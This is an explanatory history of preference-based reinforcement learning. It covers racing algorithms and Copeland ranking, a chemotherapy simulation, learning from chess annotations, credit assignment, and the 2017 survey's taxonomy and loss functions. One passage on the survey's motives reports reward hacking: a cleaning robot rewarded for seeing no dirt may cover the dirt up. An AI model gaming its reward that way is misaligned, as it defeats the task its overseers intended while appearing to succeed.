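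The method adapts a reward-based algorithm that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) described in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*. They searched for policies with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy later compared with APRIL. CMA-ES draws a handful of candidate policies at random around a central one, keeps the best few and moves the centre towards them. It also adjusts the size and direction of its random changes according to which ones worked. Both updates depend only on which candidates are best, not on how good they are. Only the step that picks the best candidates used numerical returns, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues replaced that step with one based on comparisons.

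### When one policy beats another

The rule is the one the Germans had used for actions in 2011: policy X beats policy Y if a random run of X is more likely to be better than a random run of Y than the other way round. To estimate the probability, the algorithm runs each policy n times and compares every run x of X with every run y of Y:

$$\hat{S}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[x_i \succ y_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \perp y_j]\right)$$

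≻ means "better than", ⊥ means "not comparable with", and 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Twenty runs of each policy give 400 comparisons. If X wins 250 of them, loses 110 and is incomparable in 40, its win rate is (250 + 40/2)/400, or 67.5%.

Giving half a point to each side simplifies the statistics, but it drops the 2012 distinction between incomparable and equally good runs.

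### How the winners can form a circle

Suppose a robot can look for the treasure in three ways. The expert prefers a faster success to a slower one, and any success to a fall.

| Policy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Road | Always arrives after 20 minutes |
| Bridge | Arrives after 15 minutes (60%) or falls (40%) |
| Tunnel | Arrives after 5 minutes (40%) or 30 minutes (60%) |

The bridge beats the road 60% of the time, and the road beats the tunnel 60% of the time, but the tunnel beats the bridge 64% of the time. The tunnel always wins when it takes 5 minutes (probability 0.4). When it takes 30 minutes (probability 0.6), it wins only if the robot on the bridge falls (probability 0.4). Its total chance of winning is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

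No single score per policy can put the bridge above the road, the road above the tunnel and the tunnel above the bridge. The expert's preferences are still consistent, since all the individual runs fit into one order from best to worst. The cycle appears because a run that wins by five minutes counts as much as one that wins by avoiding a fall. Comparing average utilities would avoid the cycle, but would require deciding how many points to deduct for a fall.

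### Turning wins into a ranking

CMA-ES has to keep some candidate policies and drop others, even when the preferences between them form a cycle. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore used Copeland's rule from voting theory, which ranks each policy by the number of rivals it beats. In the treasure hunt, each policy beats one rival, so all three tie.

Another rule, known as the Borda count or sum of expectations, ranks by average win rate. It puts the tunnel first (0.52), the road second (0.50) and the bridge last (0.48). The two rules can also disagree when there is a clear winner. Suppose P beats both Q and R 55% of the time, and Q beats R 95% of the time. Copeland's rule puts P first with two wins, but the average win rate puts Q first, with 0.70 against 0.55 for P.

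Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013) showed in *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences* that this happens with real data. They ranked the eight football teams that played in every German Bundesliga season from 2002 to 2012. Bayern Munich came first under all three rules they used, but VfB Stuttgart came second under Copeland's rule, fourth under a rule based on Google's PageRank, and fifth by average result.

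The argument for Copeland's rule is that it always ranks the Smith set on top. The Smith set is the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. If three of seven policies form the Smith set, each of them beats at least the four outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the three other outsiders. Ranking by average win rate doesn't guarantee this. In the example above, P alone is the Smith set, but Q has a higher average win rate.

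Copeland's rule has weaknesses too. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier (2014) pointed out in *A Survey of Preference-based Online Learning with Bandit Algorithms* that a win rate moving from 49% to 51% changes the count by a whole win. The result also depends on which other policies are present. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) criticizes the rule because adding exact copies of an option can change the winner. If a second copy of the bridge policy is added to the treasure hunt, the tunnel policy beats two rivals and every other policy beats one. This could matter in an evolutionary search, where many candidates are closely related.

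Mixing policies is another way to resolve the circular preferences. If the robot picks the road 41% of the time and the bridge and tunnel 29% each, and sticks with its choice for the whole run, none of the three policies beats the mixture. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that an unbeaten mixture exists under fairly mild conditions. The possible states must be countable, the policy's settings must lie in a closed and bounded range, small changes in settings or actions must have small effects, and preferences must depend only on the states visited. However, their algorithm did not look for such mixtures.

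### The race

If every candidate ran hundreds of times, the algorithm would waste most of the runs on policies that are obviously bad. In a race, it stops testing a policy once the result is clear. With K candidates and κ places, the race goes as follows:

1. Run each policy that still has an unsettled comparison once more.
2. Update the win rates for the unsettled pairs.
3. Put a confidence interval around each win rate. If the whole interval lies above or below one half, that pair is settled.
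4. Keep a policy once at least K − κ others are certain to have fewer wins, and drop it once at least κ others are certain to have more.
5. Repeat until every place is decided or the policies reach a maximum number of runs, n_max.

CMA-ES then uses the κ winners to produce the next generation, and a new race begins. In the 2014 experiments, each race selected three of seven candidates.

The interval is the estimated win rate plus or minus

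$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

where δ is the accepted probability that the race picks the wrong policies. The factor K²n_max is there because the algorithm calculates many intervals, and all of them have to be right.

These intervals are wide. The 2014 experiments used seven policies, a δ of 0.2 and a maximum of 100 runs. With those values, c is still 0.23 after 100 runs, so even then a policy has to have won about 73% of its comparisons with a rival for that pair to be settled. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used refinements that narrow the intervals, but races between similar policies were probably often still undecided at the maximum number of runs.

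They also started with a maximum of three runs and raised it by a quarter after each unfinished race. Three runs can't settle any pair, even if one policy wins every comparison. As published, the procedure then ranks the policies by settled wins alone, so it would have chosen the first few generations more or less by chance.

### What the race guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the race returns the κ best policies by Copeland's rule. These include the whole Smith set if it has at most κ members; otherwise, they all belong to it.

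The proof assumes that no two policies are exactly evenly matched and that n_max is large enough to settle the comparisons. The number of runs a policy needs is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between one half and the policy's win rate that is closest to one half.

The theory comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options. In their survey, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier explain that the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of options when nothing is known about how the preferences are related. For example, 7 policies form 21 pairs, and 70 policies form 2,415. Algorithms that assume a consistent order need far fewer comparisons, because some results then imply others.

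The guarantee covers only a single race, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues had no proof that successive generations converge on a good policy. Because each race compares only the current candidates, nothing in the theory prevents the search from moving from one policy to a second, then to a third and back to the first. They also suspected that requiring high certainty in each race was wasteful, since later generations can correct a poor choice.

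### Fewer runs, but not fewer comparisons

The first experiment tested the race on random numbers instead of policies. The task was to select the best five of ten random variables, with δ at 0.05 and at most 300 samples of each variable. The researchers compared their race with the older one, which averages the numbers, at ten levels of difficulty, with 1,000 repetitions at each.

In the basic versions, the preference-based race needed considerably fewer samples than the older race and was usually at least as accurate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues attributed this to the statistical efficiency of comparing all pairs. The older race was also at a disadvantage on the normally distributed variables because it requires a range of possible values. The researchers set this range to 8, which widened its intervals, whereas the preference-based race uses win rates, which always lie between 0 and 1.

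This result is stated in samples, not comparisons. If all ten variables reach 300 samples each, their 45 pairs allow about four million comparisons, which a computer can make quickly but a person can't.

### Cancer treatment again

The main test used the chemotherapy simulation from 2012 and the same rule for comparing treatments. The policy was a simple formula that turned tumour size and toxicity into a dose anywhere between 0 and 1.

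In the workshop version, every learning method had 5,000 simulated treatments to learn from. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested each resulting policy on 300 new patients and repeated the whole process 100 times. These were the death rates:

| Method | Learns from | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | – | 35.5% | 78.5% |
| Best constant dose | – | 31.8% | 76.6% |
| SARSA(λ), a standard method | Rewards | 33.7% | 75.5% |
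| CMA-ES with the older race | Rewards | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| Preference-based policy iteration | Comparisons | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| CMA-ES with the preference-based race | Comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |

No other method did better than the new one on toxicity, tumour size and death rate all at once. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of CMA-ES, because they searched the same policies in the same way. Policy iteration and SARSA(λ) could choose among only four doses, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

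The two versions had different goals, because the comparison rule gives survival absolute priority while the reward function allows other outcomes to offset a death. Each method tends to do better at what it was trained for, so the lower death rate doesn't show that comparisons are a better source of information than rewards.

The journal version gave each method 10,000 simulated treatments and showed the same split. SARSA(λ) learned fastest and collected about as much reward as the other methods, but the preference-based methods had better survival during the first 4,000 treatments. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues changed the simulation so that more patients survived, the preference-based methods had the best survival, but their total reward was no better than that of random or constant doses. The researchers concluded that the reward did not express the real objective. In the journal version's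 results for the original simulation, survival was below about 20% for every method, far lower than the workshop version's death rates imply, so the two versions' results are not directly comparable.

They had changed the simulation because two treatments that both end in death are incomparable. If 80% of patients die, at least 64% of pairs are incomparable. Suppose one policy wins 80% of the remaining pairs. If each incomparable pair counts as half a win, its overall win rate is only 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.36, or about 61%. Its lead over one half falls from 30 percentage points to 11, so the race needs almost eight times as many runs to confirm the lead.

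### The price of doing without a score

The algorithm cannot use a comparison between two policies to judge a third. Each generation consists of new policies, so it requires new comparisons. Wirth and colleagues identify this as the reason the method needs so many preferences. A learned utility avoids this problem because it can score a new policy before anyone has watched it.

The difference is large in practice. Seven policies with 20 runs each produce 8,400 comparisons in one race, and 10,000 simulated treatments are enough for about 71 such races, or roughly 600,000 comparisons. A human expert could skip most of them, because comparing each run with one run of each rival policy gives the same theoretical confidence interval, but about 30,000 judgements would remain. APRIL needed 15 judgements on its own version of the cancer problem, though with a simpler comparison rule.

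The racing method doesn't have to assume that a hidden score exists, or that particular features can express it. If a method learns a utility based on a wrong assumption, its search can favor the wrong policies, and more computation won't correct that. The racing method is therefore best suited to problems where a program can compare outcomes with little computation but nobody can justify a numerical score, as in the cancer simulation.

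Busa-Fekete and colleagues recognised that comparisons would take a long time to collect from a person or a slow simulator. They suggested training a model on the answers so far and using it to answer some of the later queries. Such a preference model can predict which of two runs is better without scoring either, as some later methods for language models also do. But the search then depends on the model's predictions about behaviour the expert has never seen, a risk the racing method had avoided.

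## Finding which moves and states earned the preference: Darmstadt's work from chess annotations to robot control, 2012 to 2016

The racing method used a comparison between two runs only to evaluate the policies that had produced them. Fürnkranz's group in Darmstadt wanted to learn more from each comparison. If a program could identify which moves or states had led to a preference, it could use that information in every later run that included them. The group began with chess, where experts had already annotated games with judgements of individual moves and positions.

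### Preferences from annotated chess games

Strong chess players publish commentaries on important games, using a standard set of symbols. Six symbols grade a move, from ?? (very poor) through ?, ?!, !? and ! to !! (very good). Seven others grade a position, from a decisive advantage for White through equality to a decisive advantage for Black. The symbols only rank moves and positions, so they don't show how many more games White would win with a moderate advantage than with a slight one.

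Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2012 paper *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* turned the move symbols into preferences. In one game, the annotator considered several replies for Black on move 13 and marked a pawn move ?!, a queen capture ? and a knight capture ??. This gives three preferences, for the pawn move over each capture and for the queen capture over the knight capture. Because each move leads to exactly one position, the program can treat these as preferences between positions.

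The researchers compared moves only if they were available in the same position, because a move marked !! may merely save a player from losing immediately. They later compared position symbols too, but only within a game, since one annotator may call an advantage decisive when another would call it moderate.

The chess annotations are judgements by real people, which is rare in this field. Many of the annotators were grandmasters, and they worked without time limits and could consult books, colleagues and computers. They had also done most of the credit assignment, because each symbol applies to a particular move or position and reflects what the annotator expects to follow from it.

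The data came from ChessBase's Mega Database 2012, which contains more than five million games. The researchers found annotations in 86,767 of these games, which yielded about 190,000 preferences from move symbols and 5.05 million from position symbols.

They used the preferences to set the weights in Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program. Cuckoo scores a position as a weighted sum of 16 features, such as the difference in material and the safety of the king, and looks ahead for moves that lead to high scores. A ranking support vector machine, which the INRIA group had also used in 2011, found weights that gave the preferred positions higher scores. Wirth notes that Gerald Tesauro had already used comparisons for training in backgammon in 1988, and that a variant of the method later helped to train the chess computer Deep Blue.

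To measure playing strength, the researchers had versions of Cuckoo with different weights play one another and calculated Elo ratings, the standard scale in chess. A lead of 100 points means the stronger player wins about five games in eight. In the 2012 study, which used only the move symbols, Cuckoo was rated 2332 with random weights and 2966 with its original, hand-tuned weights. The versions with learned weights were rated around 2600 and generally improved with more data.

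The learned weights agreed with about 65% of the annotators' move preferences and the original weights with about 66%, even though the two sets were more than 300 points apart. A neural network reached 69%, but the researchers did not test it in play because a slower evaluation would have left the program less time to look ahead.

### Missing positions or mistaken annotators?

In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) added the position symbols. The program played much better than with move symbols alone, but still worse than with its original weights. Training on a tenth of the games worked almost as well as training on all of them.

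The learned weights suggested a reason. Material had only 13% of its original weight, while threatened pieces had nearly three times theirs. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2015), in *On Learning From Game Annotations*, concluded that people annotate only interesting positions. They don't need to annotate a position where a player has lost a queen for nothing, because that player is obviously in trouble. When a queen is missing from an annotated position, the player has often sacrificed it and may be winning.

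To correct this, the researchers took positions with a decisive advantage for one side and removed another piece from the losing side. This added 3.41 million preferences in which the better side was obvious. The weight for material rose to 34% of the original, and the program became clearly stronger but still lost to the hand-tuned version.

In the thesis two years later, Wirth instead attributed the problem mainly to noise in the human judgements. The human preferences agreed with Cuckoo's original evaluation about 83% of the time when one position was decisive for White and the other for Black, but only 61% to 69% of the time when their grades were adjacent. The artificial positions might therefore have helped because they were easy to judge correctly, not because they supplied missing knowledge.

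Wirth tested this by removing every preference that contradicted the original evaluation. The algorithm then recovered the original weights, even from a random tenth of the remaining data. Wirth concluded that the annotations contained enough information but that noise kept the algorithm from using it. A loss function that limits the penalty for badly violated preferences also helped, though not enough to match the original evaluation.

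The test doesn't rule out the earlier explanation, however. Cuckoo's evaluation uses only the features of the current position, so it tends to give a brilliant queen sacrifice a very low score. Removing every disagreement removes these unusual positions along with the annotators' real mistakes. The annotator, who had studied what came next, was probably right about some of these positions. The human data may have both contained errors and misrepresented ordinary chess.

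Even in chess, it was not always obvious which position an annotator had judged. Annotators often add a line of suggested moves, and their evaluation symbol may refer to the position at the end of that line. With the 16-feature evaluation, the program learned best when the researchers applied the symbol to that final position.

### Spreading a preference over shared states

Most tasks have no library of annotated moves. According to Wirth, an expert's preference for one whole run over another gives less information than a reward function in three ways. It applies to the run as a whole instead of each step, it doesn't show how much better the preferred run is, and it has no meaning without the other run.

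Preference-based policy iteration dealt with the first problem by crediting each result to the first actions of the two roll-outs, so it learned nothing about later actions.

*EPMC* (2013), by Wirth and Fürnkranz, and *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013) used the later actions as well. EPMC stands for Every Visit Preference Monte Carlo. The algorithm learns from complete runs ("Monte Carlo") and can update its estimates for states throughout a run ("every visit"). Wirth later presented two update rules under this name, one based on probabilities and one on estimated returns.

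Both rules identify states that the two runs share but where the agent chose different actions. Outside these shared states, the agent follows the best policy it has found so far. The probabilistic rule assumes that the choices in the shared states explain the expert's preference.

Suppose two runs pass through the same two junctions. The robot turns left at both in one run and right at both in the other, and the expert prefers the run with the left turns. Before the comparison, the rule gives each left turn a 50% chance of being the better choice. It also assumes that a run's chance of being preferred equals the share of junctions where it made the better choice:

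| Where left is better | Probability before | Chance that the left run wins | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither junction | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| First junction only | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second junction only | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both junctions | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The probability that left was better at the first junction is now 1/4 + 1/2, or 0.75, and the same is true of the second. For K shared states, the same reasoning gives

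$$\Pr(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sum_{p=0}^{K} \frac{p}{K}\cdot\frac{p}{K}\binom{K}{p}\frac{1}{2^{K-1}} = \frac{K+1}{2K}$$

where p is the number of shared states in which the preferred run made the better choice, a is that run's action in state s, and a′ is the other run's action.

The algorithm then moves its stored estimate part of the way towards the new value:

$$\tilde{Q}_{\text{new}}(s,a,a') = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{Q}_{\text{old}}(s,a,a') + \alpha \Pr(a \succ a' \mid s)$$

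With a learning rate α of 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 for "left beats right" rises to 0.55. Good actions win comparisons more often than bad ones, so their estimates gradually separate.

The rule divides the credit evenly among the shared states because the preference doesn't show which one mattered. It gives a probability of 1 with one shared state, 0.625 with four, and only 0.51 with 50. A preference between two long runs with many states in common therefore changes each estimate very little.

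The rule based on returns depends on when in a run the agent reached the shared state. It assumes the reward is roughly the same at every step, as in tasks where the agent has to finish quickly or keep going for as long as possible.

Suppose a cart keeps a pole upright for 100 steps in run A and 60 steps in run B, and both runs pass through the same state at step 50. The expert prefers A. The 50 steps that followed in A are half of that run, while the 10 that followed in B are a sixth. If A's total return is at least as high as B's, what followed in A was worth at least three times as much. With discounting, the estimate is

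$$y \approx x \cdot \frac{(1-\gamma^{m_A+1})(1-\gamma^{n_B+1})}{(1-\gamma^{m_B+1})(1-\gamma^{n_A+1})}$$

Here n is the length of a run, m is the number of steps after the shared state, and x is the unknown ratio of the two total returns. The algorithm sets x to 1, a deliberately low value. For γ = 0.98, y is then about 2.6, and the algorithm records y − 1, or 1.6, in favour of A's action.

### What explicit credit assignment gained

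Wirth tested both rules on the pole, the mountain car and the acrobot, a jointed pendulum that must swing its tip up to a given height. A simulated expert compared the hidden returns. With three actions, preference-based policy iteration would have needed at least 300 comparisons for one round of learning. On the pole and the mountain car, EPMC had found a good policy by the time the older algorithm had completed one round.

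The return-based rule did much better on the pole and the acrobot, where its assumption of equal rewards was correct. It learned reliably from one comparison per round, whereas the probabilistic rule needed 15 per round for the pole and 45 for the acrobot. The two rules did about equally well on the mountain car. Updating the policy and comparing new runs usually helped more than collecting further comparisons of the old ones.

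Wirth also measured which lost information mattered most. Giving the algorithm the exact ratio of the two returns, instead of just the expert's choice, improved it only slightly. SARSA, which receives a reward at every step, did better than both versions, especially on the pole task. This suggests that the algorithm was limited mainly by the lack of feedback on individual steps, and less by not knowing how much better one run was than the other.

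Wirth tested the assumption of equal rewards by varying the penalty for each step in a 5 × 5 grid. With an average penalty of 10, the learned policy was 4.3% worse than SARSA's when the standard deviation was 1 and 16.4% worse when it was 3.33. Small violations of the assumption therefore did little harm, but the rule is poorly suited to a run spoiled by a single collision.

The comparison counts also leave out the tuning. Wirth tried 1,000 combinations of settings for the algorithm, which is possible with a simulated expert but not with a person. Both rules need runs that pass through exactly the same state. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never repeats a state exactly, so the algorithm would first have to divide the readings into a limited number of categories.

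### Numerical ratings for a robot's grasps

In the same period, Peters's robotics group in Darmstadt had a person give numerical ratings instead of comparisons. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) applied this to grasping, where there is no reliable automatic measure of success. The robot asks a human expert to rate some of its attempts and learns a reward function from the ratings, while an ordinary learning algorithm improves the grasp. The robot uses that algorithm's progress to choose which attempts the expert should rate. The learned reward also worked for a similar grasping task.

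In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which estimates its own uncertainty as well as the reward. They also tested a new way of choosing queries, using a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum. Ratings, however, require the person to use the scale consistently, and a single rating for a whole attempt doesn't show which part of the attempt earned it.

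### A reward for every state

In 2016, Wirth and colleagues dropped the search for shared states. They fitted a learned utility that gives every state its own reward, so that the score of a run is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. Each state has a list of features φ(s), and its reward is the weighted sum wᵀφ(s). For comparison k, the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected run is

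$$d_k = w^{\top}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t^{\text{preferred}}) - \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t^{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

The algorithm looks for weights that make these differences positive. Suppose one run goes through a hall and a corridor to the goal, while another goes through the same hall and corridor and hits a wall. The hall and corridor cancel out in the subtraction, so the comparison shows only that the goal should have a higher reward than the wall. With more comparisons, the algorithm can assign credit separately to states that often occur together.

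For continuous tasks, the features measure how close a state is to each of several hundred states the robot has already seen. Similar states therefore get similar rewards, and a preference between two runs also affects the rewards of states that neither run visited. But these rewards, like the INRIA group's time shares, can't directly represent a preference for doing one thing before another.

The simpler of two methods for finding the weights solves a linear program:

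$$\max_w \sum_k c(d_k), \quad |w_j| \le 1, \quad c(x) = \begin{cases} x & x > 0 \\ 2x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The linear program rewards large differences in the right direction and penalises differences in the wrong direction twice as heavily. In the example, the goal gets a weight of 1 and the wall −1. The other method samples many sets of weights according to how well they fit the comparisons, much as the INRIA group had done in 2014. Sampling took 80 to 150 seconds, while the linear program took less than a tenth of a second and performed well on every task.

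### Improving the policy without a model

Once every state has a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can improve the policy. To do this without a simulator, the algorithm stores every step the robot has taken, as a record of the state, the action and the next state. After each new comparison it does the following:

1. It recalculates the rewards for all the stored steps, using the new utility.
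2. From these steps it estimates Q(s, a), the expected return for taking action a in state s and then following the current policy.
3. It raises the probability of actions with a high Q and lowers that of the others, within a fixed limit on the total change.
4. It fits a new policy to these probabilities and uses it for the next runs.

The limit applies to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Within the limit, the best new policy has the form

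$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

where V(s) is a baseline for the state and η depends on the limit. Suppose the old policy chooses equally between two actions, and Q is one unit higher for the first. A limit of 0.11 lets its probability rise to 73%, and a limit of 0.33 lets it rise to 88%.

Small steps are useful because a utility learned from only a few comparisons may be wrong. They also keep some randomness in the policy, so the robot keeps producing varied runs for the expert to compare. Wirth and colleagues argued that this could remove the need to calculate, as APRIL did, which run would be most informative. Their algorithm made ten new runs per round and had the expert compare one that scored well with the best run so far.

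Later RLHF systems also learn a utility separately, train a policy on it and restrict how far the policy can change. But language-model training usually penalises distance from the model as it was before RLHF, whereas here each policy has to stay close only to the previous one and can move a long way over many rounds. The similarity does not prove that later systems took the idea from this work, because Peters, Mülling and Altun had already published this kind of limit in 2010 as part of relative entropy policy search.

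### Results with 15 to 40 comparisons

The expert was again simulated. It made one comparison per round, plus an extra one in the first round:

| Task | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 25 squares | 25 | Better than Programming by Feedback |
| Bicycle | 25 | Linear program and sampling about equally good |
| Pendulum swing-up | 40 | All versions slowed down at a mediocre level, then improved |
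| Acrobot | 15 | Median of 211 steps to the goal, against 385 for EPMC |

The acrobot result is the most direct evidence that learning a reward for every state makes better use of comparisons than the shared-state rules do. But it averages only ten trials, and the researchers made sure that each trial produced a usable preference within the first three rounds. Random policies seldom reach the goal within the 500-step limit, and two failed runs give the expert nothing to choose between. The bicycle results can't be compared with INRIA's, because the runs lasted only 50 steps, compared with up to 30,000 in the INRIA experiments.

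Wirth and colleagues also tuned several settings by hand on the same tasks. Their simulated expert never made a mistake, and they left noisy preferences for later work, although the chess annotations had already shown how often human judgements can disagree with a simple score.

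## The 2017 survey and its classification of methods

By 2013 researchers had several algorithms for learning from comparisons, each with its own notation and usually unstated assumptions. The organisers of the workshop that September hoped that preferences could provide the missing common theory. According to ECML/PKDD's announcement, they also wanted benchmark problems for comparing methods. Sebag's invited talk, *AI, ML, RL, Rewards, Energy, Values* (2013), went back to the 1950 idea of training a machine by mimicking education.

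Wirth and Fürnkranz presented a preliminary survey at the same workshop. They found no common definition of a preference and no agreement on what to assume about the agent's environment. Their survey covered five algorithms in two classes. Value-based algorithms assign numbers to policies or actions, while relation-based algorithms compare policies directly.

The full survey followed in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2017. Its overview has 15 entries, seven of them from the three groups. Some entries combine two papers by the same researchers. Wirth and colleagues wrote the survey at Darmstadt, except for Neumann, who had moved to the University of Lincoln. They thanked Hüllermeier and Busa-Fekete, who were not co-authors, for discussions that had greatly influenced the paper.

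The survey was submitted in December 2016 and revised in November 2017. Between those dates, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied preference-based reinforcement learning to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The final version of the survey discusses their work throughout.

On the survey's second page, Wirth and colleagues give four reasons why rewards are hard to design. The first is reward hacking, where an agent collects the reward without doing the intended task. They took it from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain and OpenAI. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Researchers in Darmstadt and Marburg already knew the other three reasons: rewards that must also guide the agent,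 events too bad for any finite penalty, and unknown trade-offs between goals.

### A decision process with preferences

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, a list of states, actions, chances and rewards. Wirth and colleagues defined a version without rewards, the Markov decision process with preferences:

$$(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$$

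S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in state s, δ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor. The new element is ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the expert prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂. If ρ is 0.8, an expert who judged the same pair ten times would choose τ₁ about eight times. The agent observes only a list of the expert's answers, not ρ itself.

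The preliminary survey of 2013 treated preferences as fixed relations. The 2017 survey includes ρ in its definition, so contradictory answers are to be expected.

A policy satisfies the preference τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it is more likely to produce τ₁ than τ₂. The probability that policy π produces a run τ is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose two runs differ only in whether the robot turns left or right at one junction, and the expert prefers the left turn. A policy that turns left 51% of the time satisfies the preference, but it still turns right nearly half the time. Wirth and colleagues therefore defined the goal as maximizing the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.02 for this policy and 1 for a policy that always turns left.

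Improving the policy on one preference may make it worse on another. The survey's framework gives each preference a weight and adds up the weighted losses. A designer could use the weights to make preferences about dangerous runs count for more, but every algorithm in the survey weighted all preferences equally.

### What the expert compares

An expert can compare two actions, two states or two whole runs. The choice determines how much of the work falls on the person and how much on the algorithm:

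| The expert compares | What the expert has to judge | What is left for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in the same state | How each action will turn out in the long run | Choosing the preferred action, and generalising to new states |
| Two states | How good the future is likely to be from each state | Finding actions that lead to better states, which requires a model of the environment |
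| Two runs | How good the behaviour was | Working out which states or actions earned the preference |

Action preferences are easy for the algorithm to use only if the expert thinks ahead. If the expert judges just the immediate effect, the preferences don't show whether a small gain now is worth a worse position later. State preferences have a similar problem. An expert may prefer a warm room to a cool one, and a cool one to a cold one, but this ranking doesn't show whether one visit to the warm room is better than three visits to the cool one.

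Wirth and colleagues considered whole runs the least demanding for the expert, and 11 of their 15 entries use them. Three use states, and one, the German algorithm of 2012, uses actions. They argue plausibly for their ranking of the three types by difficulty, but the survey reports no experiment in which people tried all three.

### What the algorithm learns

The other main choice is what to learn from the answers. Wirth and colleagues replaced the two classes of 2013 with three:

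| What the algorithm learns | Entries | From actions | From states | From whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A preference model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A utility | 11 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The racing method and Wilson's method learn a policy directly. The 2012 German algorithm learns a preference model, which predicts the better of two actions in a given state. Wirth and Fürnkranz had called the same algorithm value-based in 2013, so the survey's new class separates methods that score options from methods that only predict which option is better.

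Learning a utility assumes that the expert could rank every pair of runs. Wirth and colleagues write that a single numerical score always exists if no pairs are incomparable. This is true for a finite set of runs, provided the preferences also contain no cycles.

They further divided utilities by what receives the score:

- A **value-based** utility scores a state by the future it promises, as in chess. It depends on how the agent will play from there, so it is hard to transfer to another problem.
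- A **return-based** utility scores a whole run at once, as in INRIA's first two algorithms. This avoids credit assignment.
- A **reward-based** utility scores each step, and a run's score is the sum. Standard reinforcement learning can then improve the policy, and the same utility may still work in a different environment.

One weakness of a reward-based utility is that it assumes the expert judges each step by information that is also in the agent's description of the state. For example, a person who sees a child behind the robot may dislike a step backwards that looks harmless in the robot's data.

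One argument for utilities in the 2013 survey was that they allow the use of standard reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues make much the same argument for the reward models of modern RLHF, and add that developers can test a reward model separately from the policy.

In the 2017 survey's overview, 11 of the 15 entries learn a utility. Kaufmann and colleagues, who call their own survey its "canonical continuation", nevertheless describe the 2017 survey as mainly about methods that derive no reward model. Their description is fairer if "reward model" means only a score for individual steps, which fewer than half of the entries learn.

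Wirth and colleagues list no special requirements for two methods in their overview, the Darmstadt method of 2016 and the method of Christiano and colleagues. Every other method has at least one, such as a known model of the environment, a short list of possible actions, or a policy with a fixed set of adjustable parameters. Both methods compare runs, learn a reward for each step, rely on randomness in the policy for variety, and collect new preferences after every round of policy improvement. Wirth and colleagues also note that the two update their policies in comparable ways. The main difference is that Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks, which can represent more complicated utilities but needed several hundred preferences or more instead of a few dozen.

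### Seven ways to fit a utility

Fitting a utility U requires a loss function, which measures how badly the utility disagrees with the expert's answer. For most methods in the survey, the loss depends only on d, the preferred run's score minus the other run's. If d is positive, the utility agrees with the expert.

Wirth and colleagues collected seven loss functions. Five of them have the form −ln p, where p is the probability that the expert would give the observed answer if the utility were correct. Two of the seven come from researchers outside the three groups. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee taught a robot to hand over a bottle, and Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami worked on dialogue systems.

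The last three columns below give the loss for three values of d, with σ = 1, m = 1, N = 10 preferences and a maximum threshold of 1:

| Name | Formula | Used by | d = −0.5 | d = 0.5 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | max(0, 1 − d) | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 and 2012; the chess studies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | −d if d > 0, otherwise −2d | Darmstadt, 2016 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |
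| Cumulative | p = Φ(d / (√2 σ)) | Kupcsik and colleagues | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐᵈ) | Christiano and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0/1 | p = 1 if d > 0, otherwise 0 | Sugiyama and colleagues | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | p = (N − 1)/N × (0/1) + 1/N × sigmoid | Darmstadt, 2016 | 3.28 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
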